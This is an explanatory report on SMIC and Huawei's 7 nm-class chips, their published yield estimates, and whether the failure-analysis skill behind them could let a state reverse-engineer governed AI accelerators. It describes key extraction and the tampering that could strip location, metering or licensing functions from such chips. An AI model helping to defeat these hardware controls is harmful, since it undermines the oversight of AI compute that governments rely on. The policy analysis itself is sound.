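# What SMIC's and Huawei's advanced chips show about China's ability to analyse foreign AI chips

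## Chip yield, failure analysis and governed AI chips

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Chinese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, produces processors for the Chinese technology group Huawei. Its manufacturing process packs transistors about as densely as the 7-nanometre process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, but without the most advanced lithography machines, which export controls keep out of China. Making such chips in quantity normally takes engineers who can find one faulty transistor among billions, cut through the chip at that spot and examine it under an electron microscope. People with those skills might also be able to take apart a foreign chip and understand it. This matters for AI policy because some proposals for governing AI depend on chips that report on their own use or limit it, and a chip's owner may want to remove those functions.

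### Dies, nodes and yield

A chip factory makes chips on wafers, which are silicon discs usually 300 millimetres across. It builds many copies of the same circuit side by side on each wafer, adding the transistors and the metal wires between them one layer at a time. Each copy is called a die. The manufacturer then tests the dies, saws the wafer apart and seals the working dies in packages. A phone processor's die covers about one square centimetre, while the die of an AI accelerator, a chip for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models, can cover eight.

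A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Names like "7 nm" once matched a physical length on the chip, but they are now only labels. A 7 nm-class process has a transistor density close to that of TSMC's N7 and N6 processes, roughly 90 to 115 million transistors per square millimetre at the densest. SMIC has three such processes, called N+1, N+2 and N+3.

Lithography machines use light to project the pattern of each layer onto the wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which can print very fine layers in a single step. SMIC has to use older machines with a longer wavelength and print each of its finest layers in several steps, a technique called multi-patterning. Every extra step takes time and gives a misalignment or stray particle another chance to cause a defect.

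Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. The simplest formula for it is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. It comes from elementary probability. If defects land at random and independently of each other, a die of area A collects A × D of them on average, and the chance that it collects none at all is exp(−A × D).

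Yield depends heavily on chip area. If D is 0.1, a one-square-centimetre phone processor yields about 90 percent and an eight-square-centimetre accelerator about 45 percent. If D rises to 0.5, the phone processor still yields 61 percent, but the accelerator yields only about 2 percent. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates for SMIC. A factory can therefore make phone processors at a tolerable yield on a process that produces very few working large AI chips.

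Real yields differ from the formula's predictions. Defects tend to cluster, and several defects on one die kill only that die, so the true yield is usually somewhat higher than the formula gives for the same average D. Designers also rescue damaged dies by switching off a faulty part and selling the rest as a lesser product. But a die without defects can still run too slowly or too hot to sell. Yields quoted for the same chip may therefore differ in which dies they count as good.

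### From a failed chip to a fix

D falls when engineers find out why chips are failing and change the process or the design. The industry calls this yield learning. Failure analysis is the part that finds where and why a particular chip failed, and it normally has five stages.

The first step is an electrical test, in which a machine feeds the die known inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Designers build extra test circuits into a processor for this purpose. With these circuits and the design files, engineers can trace a wrong output to a limited set of suspect gates and wires.

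Fault localization narrows the search further, from the whole chip to a small region or a single transistor. Some instruments detect the faint light or heat that a leaking transistor or short circuit gives off. For the last step, engineers may use nanoprobing, touching individual transistors with very fine needles to measure them electrically.

The analyst then cross-sections the chip at the chosen spot with a focused ion beam (FIB), an instrument that removes or deposits material with a fine beam of ions. This exposes the chip's layers from the side for imaging. For the smallest features, the analyst lifts out a very thin slice and images it in near-atomic detail with a transmission electron microscope (TEM).

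The microscope image may show a broken wire or a gap where metal should be. Engineers then have to find the root cause, which could be a misaligned exposure, residue from an etching step, a machine drifting out of calibration or a layout that prints badly. Finally, they change the process recipe or the design and run a new batch of wafers to see whether the fix worked. Only a small sample of failed dies reaches the microscope. Much of the remaining diagnosis relies on inspection machines on the production line and statistics from many wafers.

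Circuit edit uses one of the same instruments, the focused ion beam, to cut or add wires on a finished chip. Engineers usually do this to test a fix for a design mistake before ordering new masks, the patterned plates that the lithography machine projects from. A set of masks for a 7 nm-class chip costs millions of dollars and takes weeks to arrive, so it is worth trying the fix on one or two chips first. Circuit edit is mainly a way to debug designs. Rewiring a single die doesn't reduce the particles and misalignments that lower a process's yield, so a rising yield is only indirect evidence that a company is good at circuit edit.

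### SMIC, Huawei and HiSilicon

SMIC, founded in Shanghai in 2000, is China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, sells telecommunications equipment, phones and, increasingly, AI computers. Its chip arm, HiSilicon, designs the Kirin processors for its phones and the Ascend accelerators for its data centres. HiSilicon has no large factory of its own, so TSMC made its best chips until US export rules stopped it in September 2020. SMIC has since taken over that work, and Huawei phones with SMIC's 7 nm-class processors went on sale in 2023.

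*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies even after its break with TSMC. A Huawei accelerator is therefore not necessarily evidence of what SMIC can do.

The division of labour also affects who does the failure analysis. Diagnosing a difficult fault may require both SMIC's knowledge of its process and HiSilicon's knowledge of its circuits.

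### What a governed accelerator would do

A governed accelerator is an AI chip with built-in functions that report on its use, or limit it, under a rule or an agreement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of function. A chip could report how much computation a training run used, in a form that an outsider can check, without exposing the model itself. It could show which other chips it is connected to, since training a leading model takes many thousands of accelerators exchanging data at high speed, and a rule might cap the size of such a cluster. It could prove its location. It could also work only with a valid licence, which is called offline licensing.

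Physical analysis matters because each of these functions depends on something inside the chip. For example, a chip can prove its identity by signing its reports with a secret cryptographic key, but someone who copied the key could sign false reports. A licence check is circuitry or low-level software, and it works only while nobody alters it. The worry is reverse engineering, which means working out a chip's structure or circuit from the physical object, without its maker's files. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want protection strong enough to withstand well-resourced attackers, possibly including states.

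In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness, from currently deployable to speculative. Ansari classed some methods that need no new silicon as deployable, such as using cloud providers' billing records or metering a building's electricity. Ansari classed on-chip metering, in which the accelerator keeps a count of its own operations that its owner cannot falsify, as still needing research and development. Across the field, the mechanisms that an international treaty would need most were among the least mature.

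Chips have enough room for metering hardware. One design that Ansari describes spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the die, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use less than 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100, a widely used accelerator. But each block is exposed because no common protective boundary surrounds them. Another design puts a single supervising processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to harden but creates a single point of failure. The cheapest option would reuse the H100's existing performance counters, but engineers built those for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest choice against a hostile owner.

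Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such functions fully, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If a firm began now, its chips would be widespread in roughly 2032 to 2034. They would therefore have to withstand the Chinese laboratories of the 2030s, and today's evidence about SMIC and Huawei is useful mostly as a guide to what those laboratories could have by then.

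Ansari proposes a standard of tamper-evident hardware, which shows afterwards that someone has opened it. Tamper-responsive hardware goes further by disabling itself or erasing its secrets when opened. Evidence of tampering mainly deters covert adversaries, who must avoid being caught breaking a rule, and is much less of a deterrent to overt adversaries, who break it openly.

### What exists in December 2026

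Location verification has progressed furthest. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. NVIDIA introduced it in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

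Fleet Intelligence is software that locates chips using data from the servers and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server's query within one millisecond can be no more than 100 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip look more distant by delaying the answer, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of about 20 miles accuracy at best. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China. The article adds that NVIDIA named no start date.

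The requirement partly reverses NVIDIA's earlier position. In August 2025 the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and ..." (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's judgement that the new programme departs from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. But checking a chip's location is much milder than switching it off, and NVIDIA has not announced a kill switch.

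No US law yet requires even the milder function. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would do so. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on the chips it covers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, objected in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) retells an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled NVIDIA representatives saying in private that of course they could do it. Foster had nothing from them in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment.

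The bill has since become looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department a year and accepts periodic on-site audits as one of several possible "chip security mechanisms". Rehman, who is not a lawyer, reads the bill as requiring only one of these mechanisms, chosen by the department. On that reading, an accelerator with no special circuitry could comply through on-site audits alone.

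The bill also would not compel anyone to build limits into a chip. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, quotes a clause saying the bill should not be read as requiring anything that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group calls this a prohibition, but the quoted words mean only that the law does not require such features. Stronger functions could still come later, because the 2025 text orders the government to assess further security mechanisms, according to AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), a machine-written summary in a database of AI legislation.

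The bill now looks likely to pass. Congress is considering it as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites a Politico report. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed to go into the defence package, and describes the duty in its present form as location tracking or inventory monitoring. As of 5 December, neither chamber had voted on the final package.

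Today's arrangements rely on software, paperwork and site visits, so a company that wanted to cheat on them would have little use for an ion beam. Laboratory skill would become decisive only if governments came to rely on functions inside the chip. The most demanding of these functions, metering that an owner cannot falsify and enforcement in hardware, are still research projects.

### The inference in four premises

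The argument from SMIC's and Huawei's chips to the security of governed accelerators has four premises:

1. SMIC and Huawei reached volume production with a 7 nm-class process.
2. Reaching it required advanced failure analysis.
3. Engineers in China did that analysis.
4. The same skill would work on foreign governed accelerators.

If all four premises hold, China could take such accelerators apart and understand how they enforce their rules. Those who think the production proves transferable analysis skill dispute none of the premises. Those who think the production record proves less than it seems dispute premises 2 and 3, because SMIC may have accepted poor yields or relied on foreign suppliers for the hardest work. They consider premise 4 unproven even if those two are true. Those who think scale matters more than skill can accept the first three premises, but they dispute premise 4 in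 the sense that matters for enforcement, because understanding one chip in a laboratory falls far short of defeating the protections on tens of thousands of chips in use.

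## What SMIC and Huawei have produced, and at what yields

The first premise is the easiest to check, because Huawei sells the chips in shops. Laboratories outside China have bought them, opened them and measured their transistors, so there is little doubt about which processes SMIC is using. Yield is much harder to determine, because a chip on sale has already passed its factory tests and doesn't show how many others on the same wafer failed. SMIC publishes no yield figures, so the available figures are analysts' estimates, one consultant's model and remarks from unnamed insiders.

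### From a bitcoin miner to the Kirin 9030

SMIC's N+1 process became known in 2022, when it was found in a MinerVa bitcoin-mining chip. In *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, Abt judged its features small enough to count as 7 nm, a big jump from SMIC's previous known process, at 14 nm. Mining chips are an easy first product for a new process because they are usually small and repeat one simple circuit many times, so a defect does little harm. Abt expected SMIC's production capacity to be very limited. Abt also noted that a teardown reveals a chip's structures, materials and dimensions, but not which machines made them.

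N+2 was a bigger commercial step. It appeared in August 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, the processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights, the Canadian laboratory that analysed the MinerVa chip, measured the die at 107 mm² and concluded from features on it that SMIC had made it. The die was only 2% larger than that of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on a 5 nm process. Huawei later used N+2 for the Kirin 9010 and 9020. Other Chinese designers, including Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads, adopted it for AI chips, according to *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025), from the Taiwanese market researcher TrendForce.

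The Kirin X90, the processor in the folding laptop that Huawei launched in May 2025, was again made on N+2, as TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported that June. Reports in China had described it as a 5 nm chip. TechInsights took the use of N+2 as a sign that SMIC could not yet make anything finer at scale.

By December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) had identified the new process in the Kirin 9030, from the Mate 80 Pro Max phone, and found it significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) was more favourable, describing N+3 as approaching 5 nm-class technology and remarking on its "rapid maturity". Maturity should mean a stable yield, which images of a finished chip cannot establish. Wccftech's *Huawei’s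 Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* summarises TechInsights' position as being that N+3 extends SMIC's existing process to somewhere between 7 nm and 5 nm. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* later reconstructed the manufacturing sequence, including the complete set of masks.

The fullest open measurements of SMIC's N+3 process come from *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, June 2026). Ahmad and Wagner cut through a Kirin 9030 Pro and compared it under an electron microscope with the Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on its N6 process. The gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, was 57 nm on both. SMIC's standard cells, the ready-made blocks from which designers assemble a processor, were 228 nm tall, against 240 nm for TSMC's. Ahmad and Wagner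 used these dimensions to calculate densities of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. This 5% difference matches the difference in cell height, so SMIC's lead comes entirely from its shorter cells.

That density makes the wiring harder to manufacture. The tightest metal pitch, the spacing of the finest wires, is 32.5 nm on N+3, compared with about 40 nm on N+2 and N6. SMIC's lithography machines cannot print lines that close together even with double patterning. The cross-sections are consistent with quadruple patterning, in which two successive rounds of deposition and etching turn each printed line into four, adding masks and cost. Intel's latest laptop processors have a looser pitch of 36 nm on the same layer, but Ahmad and Wagner call that comparison cherry-picked because these short local wires are only one part of a process. Although the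 measurements come from a handful of cuts and the smallest dimensions are approximate, they put N+3 firmly in the 7 nm class. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as a three-year-old Android flagship.

Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, gains density by stacking circuits. Huawei launched it on 7 September 2026 in a tri-folding phone, and TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) describes two layers of circuits with vertical connections between them. Each die measures 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or about 121 mm², according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report on photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights. One die holds the computing logic. The other is mostly cache and input-output circuits, which *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) also notes.

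Li (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* that Huawei claims 55% more transistor density for the Kirin 9050 Pro at the same process node. Huawei counts two layers of transistors over one footprint, so the figure is not evidence of a finer process. Ahmad and Wagner objected to this way of counting before the chip went on sale. They calculated that an AMD accelerator due in 2026 would reach 460 million transistors per square millimetre by the same method, compared with the 295 million that Huawei plans for 2031.

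The process SMIC used for each layer is less clear. A commentator quoted by IT之家 infers from the photographs that the logic layer uses N+3 and the memory layer uses N+2, though photographs taken from above are weaker evidence than a cross-section. According to longform.social, a blog that summarises Huawei's technical paper, both layers use N+3.

### The published yields

Most of the public yield figures are from 2025. In *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, LaPedus quotes two of the main sources. Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, estimated from supply-chain contacts that SMIC's 7 nm yield was 60 to 70%, up from under 40% in late 2023. Sam Wang, a consultant, modelled three Huawei designs (a phone processor and two AI accelerators). The article does not list the "certain assumptions" Wang's results depend on or give the chip areas.

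Another much-repeated figure is a yield of nearly 40% for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025. It comes from a single *Financial Times* report from February 2025, which relied on two unnamed people. The report also said that the yield had doubled in a year, that the production line had become profitable for the first time, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100*, TrendForce, and Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* all retell that report rather than independently confirming it.

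There is less evidence about N+3. TrendForce gave an estimate in December 2025, and two discussion forums, SemiWiki and *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, carry reposted figures of uncertain origin.

| Yield | Process and chip | Date | Where it comes from | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40%, later 60–70% | 7 nm (N+2), in a discussion of phones | Late 2023; 2025 | TD Cowen, in LaPedus | Analyst's supply-chain enquiries |
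| 46% down to 25% | 7 nm class, phone processor to large accelerator | 2025 | Wang, in LaPedus | Model |
| 36% down to 15% | 5 nm class, same three designs | 2025 | Wang, in LaPedus | Model |
| Below 20% | "5.5 nm" pilot line, no chip named | 2025 | TD Cowen, in LaPedus | Analyst's belief |
| 20%, later nearly 40% | Ascend 910C | Early 2024; February 2025 | *Financial Times*, in Wccftech | Two unnamed insiders |
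| Around 20% | N+3 and N+4, no chip named | December 2025 | TrendForce | Analyst's estimate |
| Around 30% | "5 nm", no chip named | 2025 | SemiWiki | Reposted expectation |
| At least 50% | N+3, for the Ascend 950 | Before mass production | *Chinese semiconductor thread II* | Reposted target |

None of these yield figures is a measurement like the 57 nm gate pitch. Half of them are also reported without naming the chip, so its area is unknown, and without the area we can infer little about the process from the yield.

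### Checking the figures against each other

The yield formula, Y = exp(−A × D), offers a rough way to compare figures for different chips. Each of the Ascend 910C's two logic dies covers about 665 mm², according to the research group Epoch AI. If 40% of those dies work, the defect density is

D = −ln(0.40) / 6.65 ≈ 0.138 per square centimetre,

or about 0.14. On the same process, a 400 mm² die should then yield exp(−4.0 × 0.138), about 58%. A phone processor of 140 mm², roughly the size of the Kirin 9020 and 9030, should yield about 82%.

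TD Cowen's figure for phones is well below that. A yield of 60 to 70% on a 140 mm² die implies a D of 0.25 to 0.36, at which a 665 mm² accelerator would yield only 9 to 18%. Both estimates refer to SMIC's 7 nm production in 2025, and under the simple formula they can't both be right.

Wang's figures fit the formula even less well. A 46% yield on a 140 mm² phone processor implies a D of 0.55, at which a 665 mm² accelerator would yield 2.5%, a tenth of the model's 25%. The formula would give yields of 46% and 25% only if the accelerator were less than twice the size of the phone processor.

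The usual correction is to let defects cluster. A common formula for this is

Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α),

where a smaller α means tighter clustering. At α = 2, a value that chipmakers have often assumed, a 46% yield on the phone processor goes with about 9% on the accelerator. Reaching 25% takes an α of about 0.4, which is very tight clustering.

Spare circuits and the sale of partly working dies would also raise yields, especially for accelerators, which consist largely of identical computing cores and memory blocks. This alone would explain Wang's figures only if the accelerator could tolerate any defect on about 60% of its area and the phone processor could tolerate none, which is a generous assumption but not an absurd one.

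Some losses hardly depend on chip size. A processing error can ruin a whole wafer, and a machine that drifts out of calibration can leave every transistor in a region too slow. If such problems made just under half of all dies unusable, regardless of size, a D of only 0.12 would reproduce both of Wang's numbers.

The model may be consistent after all, but it allows two very different explanations for SMIC's lost chips. If D is 0.55, SMIC has a serious problem with particles and other random defects. If D is 0.12, it has few such defects and loses most of its chips to poor process control or to designs that print badly. The published figures are not enough to tell which is right, and this matters for the second premise because the two kinds of fault call for different diagnostic work.

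The evidence that yields have risen is stronger than the evidence for any particular yield. TD Cowen's contacts said phone yields rose from under 40% to at least 60% in about two years, and the *Financial Times*' sources said Ascend yields doubled in one year. On the 107 mm² Kirin 9000S, a yield under 40% implies a defect density (D) above 0.85, so by TD Cowen's account D fell by more than half. N+2 also spread from one phone in 2023 to most of China's AI chip designers by 2025, which is consistent with rising yields.

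### Ascend dies from TSMC

The *Financial Times* figure has a further weakness because many Ascend 910C dies did not come from SMIC. Early press reports, which TrendForce repeated, described the 910C as a fully in-house chip on N+2. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had analysed one. In October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found logic dies made by TSMC in multiple samples, and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had examined in October 2024, and that it had since halted production and sales.

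SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the TSMC stockpile at more than 2.9 million dies, well above the 2 million in the allegation that CSIS cites. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that this was enough for 800,000 units of the older Ascend 910B, which has one logic die, and 1.05 million of the two-die 910C. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those shipments would have needed between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies, so on these estimates the TSMC stockpile alone could have supplied the dies for every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in the two years.

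It almost certainly didn't, since SemiAnalysis includes SMIC-made dies in its totals and Huawei will have lost some of the TSMC dies in testing and packaging. But the shipments up to the end of 2025 cannot show that SMIC was making large dies in quantity. If the *Financial Times*' sources were counting all 910Cs, the 40% figure also combines yields from SMIC's and TSMC's processes. The shipment totals are also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that Huawei made 200,000 Ascends in 2024 and planned to make 400,000 in 2025, at most half of SemiAnalysis' numbers.

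Cambricon's Siyuan 590 accelerator offers some separate evidence that SMIC makes large chips on N+2. TrendForce estimates that SMIC makes the accelerator on that process and reports volume production since the third quarter of 2024. No published teardown supports the attribution.

The evidence for the first premise therefore comes mainly from phones. TD Cowen estimated SMIC's 7 nm capacity in 2025 at about 20,000 wafers a month, with Huawei taking about 15,000. A wafer fits roughly 450 dies of 140 mm². If Huawei had used all its wafers for phone processors, it would have had over 4 million working ones a month at a 65% yield, or about 3 million at Wang's 46%. Huawei presumably used some of the wafers for Ascend chips, but SMIC could still mass-produce phone processors at any of the yields that analysts have published for N+2.

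### Smaller dies and stacked ones

Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 950, uses N+3 and has two dies of about 400 mm² each, down from two of about 665 mm² in the 910C. Epoch AI considers yield the likely reason for the smaller dies, because the 950 depends far more heavily on SMIC. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise presents smaller dies, joined by advanced packaging, as the way for Chinese AI chip companies to reach reasonable yields. N+3's higher density explains only part of the reduction. Based on gate pitch and cell height, a 665 mm² circuit on N+2 would shrink to about 545 mm² on N+3.

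At a defect density (D) of 0.14, one wafer yields enough good dies for about 16 accelerators with the old die size or 41 with the new one. At 0.5, it yields enough for one or two with the old size or nearly ten with the new one. Smaller dies therefore help most when a company expects many defects, although each accelerator made with them contains 40% less logic silicon.

Stacking can lower yields. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* quotes a Taiwanese professor, B.W. Yang, as saying that Huawei's preferred bonding method joins two whole wafers before they are cut into dies. A good die may therefore be bonded to a bad one, so the stack's yield is the product of the two layers' yields. With two 121 mm² dies and a defect density (D) of 0.14 per cm², each layer yields about 85% and the stack about 72%. If TrendForce's 20% for N+3 referred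 to a phone processor of 140 mm², each layer would yield 25% and the stack 6%. Spare memory cells in the cache layer would raise both stack yields somewhat.

longform.social relays a Huawei claim of nearly 100% yield with redundancy, but that covers the connections between the layers and not the dies themselves. The commentator in IT之家 suspects a low overall yield, because Huawei reserves the chip for the most expensive models of its Mate 90 phones. Scarce supply would explain that choice, but so would ordinary marketing.

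The closest public figure to a yield for the Ascend 950 is the forum's 50% target, which would mean a D of 0.17. Production volume provides a loose check on the yield. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million good dies, and each wafer has room for about 140 dies. SMIC would need to process about 26,000 wafers that year at a 58% yield, or about 76,000 at 20%. Both are feasible, since SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity in 2025 at nearly 50,000 wafers a month.

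A much lower yield is not feasible. If TrendForce's 20% yield applied to phone processors, the 400 mm² dies would yield about 1%, and SMIC would need 1.5 million wafers, more than twice its annual advanced capacity. Either the 20% refers to larger chips, or N+3 has improved since December 2025, or Huawei is making far fewer Ascend 950s than Epoch AI estimates. The last is possible because Epoch AI inferred its total from memory supplies and press reports of Huawei's plans.

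## The view that this production proves transferable analysis skill

SMIC and Huawei have made millions of 7 nm-class phone processors, whatever the exact yield. A general argument from engineers who build protections into chips would make this a security concern. Best (2020), in *Understanding Anti-Tamper Technology*, reasoned that bringing a leading-edge processor of 10 billion transistors to market takes leading-edge failure-analysis equipment, because engineers have to debug the chip on its way to mass production. Best argued that a national laboratory or other state-funded attacker has access to the same equipment and can use it on someone else's security chip. Best works for Rambus, which sells anti-tamper circuits and so has a commercial interest in presenting attackers as formidable. But Rahman and Asadizanjani (2019), two academics at the University of Florida, had already made much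 the same point in *Failure Analysis for Hardware Assurance and Security*. They wrote that demand for higher yield had helped drive progress in failure-analysis tools, and that an adversary could use those tools to extract cryptographic keys, firmware and designs.

Nobody seems to have applied this argument to SMIC or Huawei in print, so the version given here is a reconstruction. Ansari places nation-states in the top tier of attackers and assumes that they have specialised failure-analysis laboratories, without asking which states have them or how good they are. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes spreading thousands of security blocks across an AI chip, comes closer to the argument. It notes that states involved in designing and manufacturing chips may already have relevant expertise and tools.

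The argument for this view would start with the number of transistors on the chips. At N+3's peak density, a 140 mm² processor like the Kirin 9030 has room for up to 16 billion transistors, which puts it in the class that Best considered leading-edge in 2020. SMIC's yields have also risen, and raising yields takes much more analysis than getting a first chip to work. If engineers in China did this analysis, China has people who routinely find and examine single transistors inside a finished chip, and they could also examine an NVIDIA accelerator.

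### Why trial and error is too slow

The defect density D is a sum of contributions from many causes, such as particles, misaligned layers and incomplete etching. If the causes act independently, the yield is

Y = exp(−A × (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …)),

and removing the first cause multiplies the yield by exp(A × D₁). Removing a cause that contributes 0.1 defects per square centimetre would raise the yield of a 140 mm² phone processor by about 15%, and would nearly double that of a 665 mm² accelerator die. A company that wants to make AI chips therefore gains a lot from each cause it finds.

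But it has to find them among a great many steps. Leading-edge chips need more than 60 layers of lithography, each with its own deposition and etching, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*. By a common rule of thumb, each layer takes a day or more, so a wafer spends two to three months in the factory. The rise in SMIC's phone-chip yields that TD Cowen's contacts reported took about two years, which is time for only eight to twelve full rounds of changing something and waiting to see whether more chips work. Factories can test more changes in that time by running experiments in parallel and building test wafers with only some of the layers. Even so, each of the dozens of steps has several settings, and engineers who guessed would rarely pick the right one. *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* (2026), a conference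 paper on 2 nm chips, describes yield improvement as continuous refinement of the process based on accurate failure analysis.

Testing, diagnosis, laboratory work and process changes form a loop, in which the test results from each new batch of wafers start the next round. Statistics from many wafers rank the suspected faults, so the laboratory can check the most important ones first. Semiconductor Engineering's *Complete End-To-End Closed-Loop Product Yield Ramp And Learning* describes how easily this loop breaks down. Test engineers, designers, process engineers and the laboratory often pass data to each other by hand, and the laboratory's findings may never reach the software that generated the list of suspected faults. Getting these groups to work together is harder than buying a microscope, and a factory that raises its yields has presumably done it.

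### A failing memory cell

Chipmakers often qualify a new process using static random-access memory (SRAM), the type in a processor's caches, as Song and Safran note in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* (2018), a trade magazine. SRAM consists of millions of nearly identical cells, usually with six transistors each. The tester writes a value to every cell and reads it back. When a cell returns the wrong value, its address gives its position on the die, so the software has little left to diagnose.

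Saujauddin, Davidson and Chen (2020), in *SRAM Physical Failure Analysis Challenges in Technology Nodes Beyond 14 nm*, describe how analysts examined one such cell at the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries. The failures formed a triangle on the wafer. The analysts first used the standard method, cutting through the cell with a focused ion beam and photographing it with a scanning electron microscope (SEM). An SEM is quicker to use than a TEM but shows less detail, and the image was inconclusive.

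They then took a new sample, removed its layers from the top down and touched the cell's transistors with nanoprobes. One transistor switched on at the wrong voltage, so they knew where to cut the thin slice for the TEM. The TEM showed that the transistor's gate had formed abnormally.

To fix a fault diagnosed this way, process engineers would ask which gate-forming step could have caused it and which machine could have left a triangle, since a random particle wouldn't produce a repeating shape. If they suspected an etching machine, they might run half a batch through it with a new recipe and half with the old one, then compare the number of failing cells in the triangle. If the new recipe worked, it would become the standard.

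Sometimes a TEM image isn't enough either. In another case that Saujauddin and colleagues describe, the fault was in a fin, the thin upright ridge of silicon that carries a transistor's current. TEM images from the side and from above showed the defect but did not help the process engineers understand it. A three-dimensional reconstruction by TEM tomography showed that part of the fin had been etched away and that gate material had filled the hole. The engineers then knew which kind of process step to investigate.

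### A failing logic circuit

A logic fault shows up only as a wrong output, which any of thousands of gates upstream may have caused. Scan chains make the search easier. In test mode, they link the processor's storage elements into long strings, so that the tester can shift known values in and results out. Software then works backwards from the errors to locate the fault. According to Knowles, of the design-software company Mentor, the software needs a description of the design, the test patterns and the tester's record of failures. The physical layout narrows the search further.

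The resulting list can be quite good. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breakthrough For Scan Diagnosis With Machine Learning* describes software that looks for faults inside the standard cells as well as in the wires between them. In one experiment, engineers used it to choose eight dies for laboratory analysis and found the predicted defect in six.

*Yield and Failure Analysis of FinFET Source to Drain Leakage* gives an example from GlobalFoundries' 14 nm process. A small share of dies, located in a ring on the wafer, failed a scan-chain test depending on the supply voltage. The analysts used a laser and light-emission microscopy to trace the fault to particular transistors in one storage element. Nanoprobing showed that current was leaking through transistors that should have been off.

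The analysts then stripped off the layers, inspected the transistors with an SEM and cut through them with an ion beam, but saw nothing unusual. They found a clue only through chemical analysis in a TEM, which showed dopant (an impurity that makes silicon conduct) at the top of the leaking fin. They still did extensive further work before settling on an explanation. To confirm a suspected cause in a case like this, engineers would change one step, such as an implant or a heat treatment, on part of a batch and see whether the ring disappeared.

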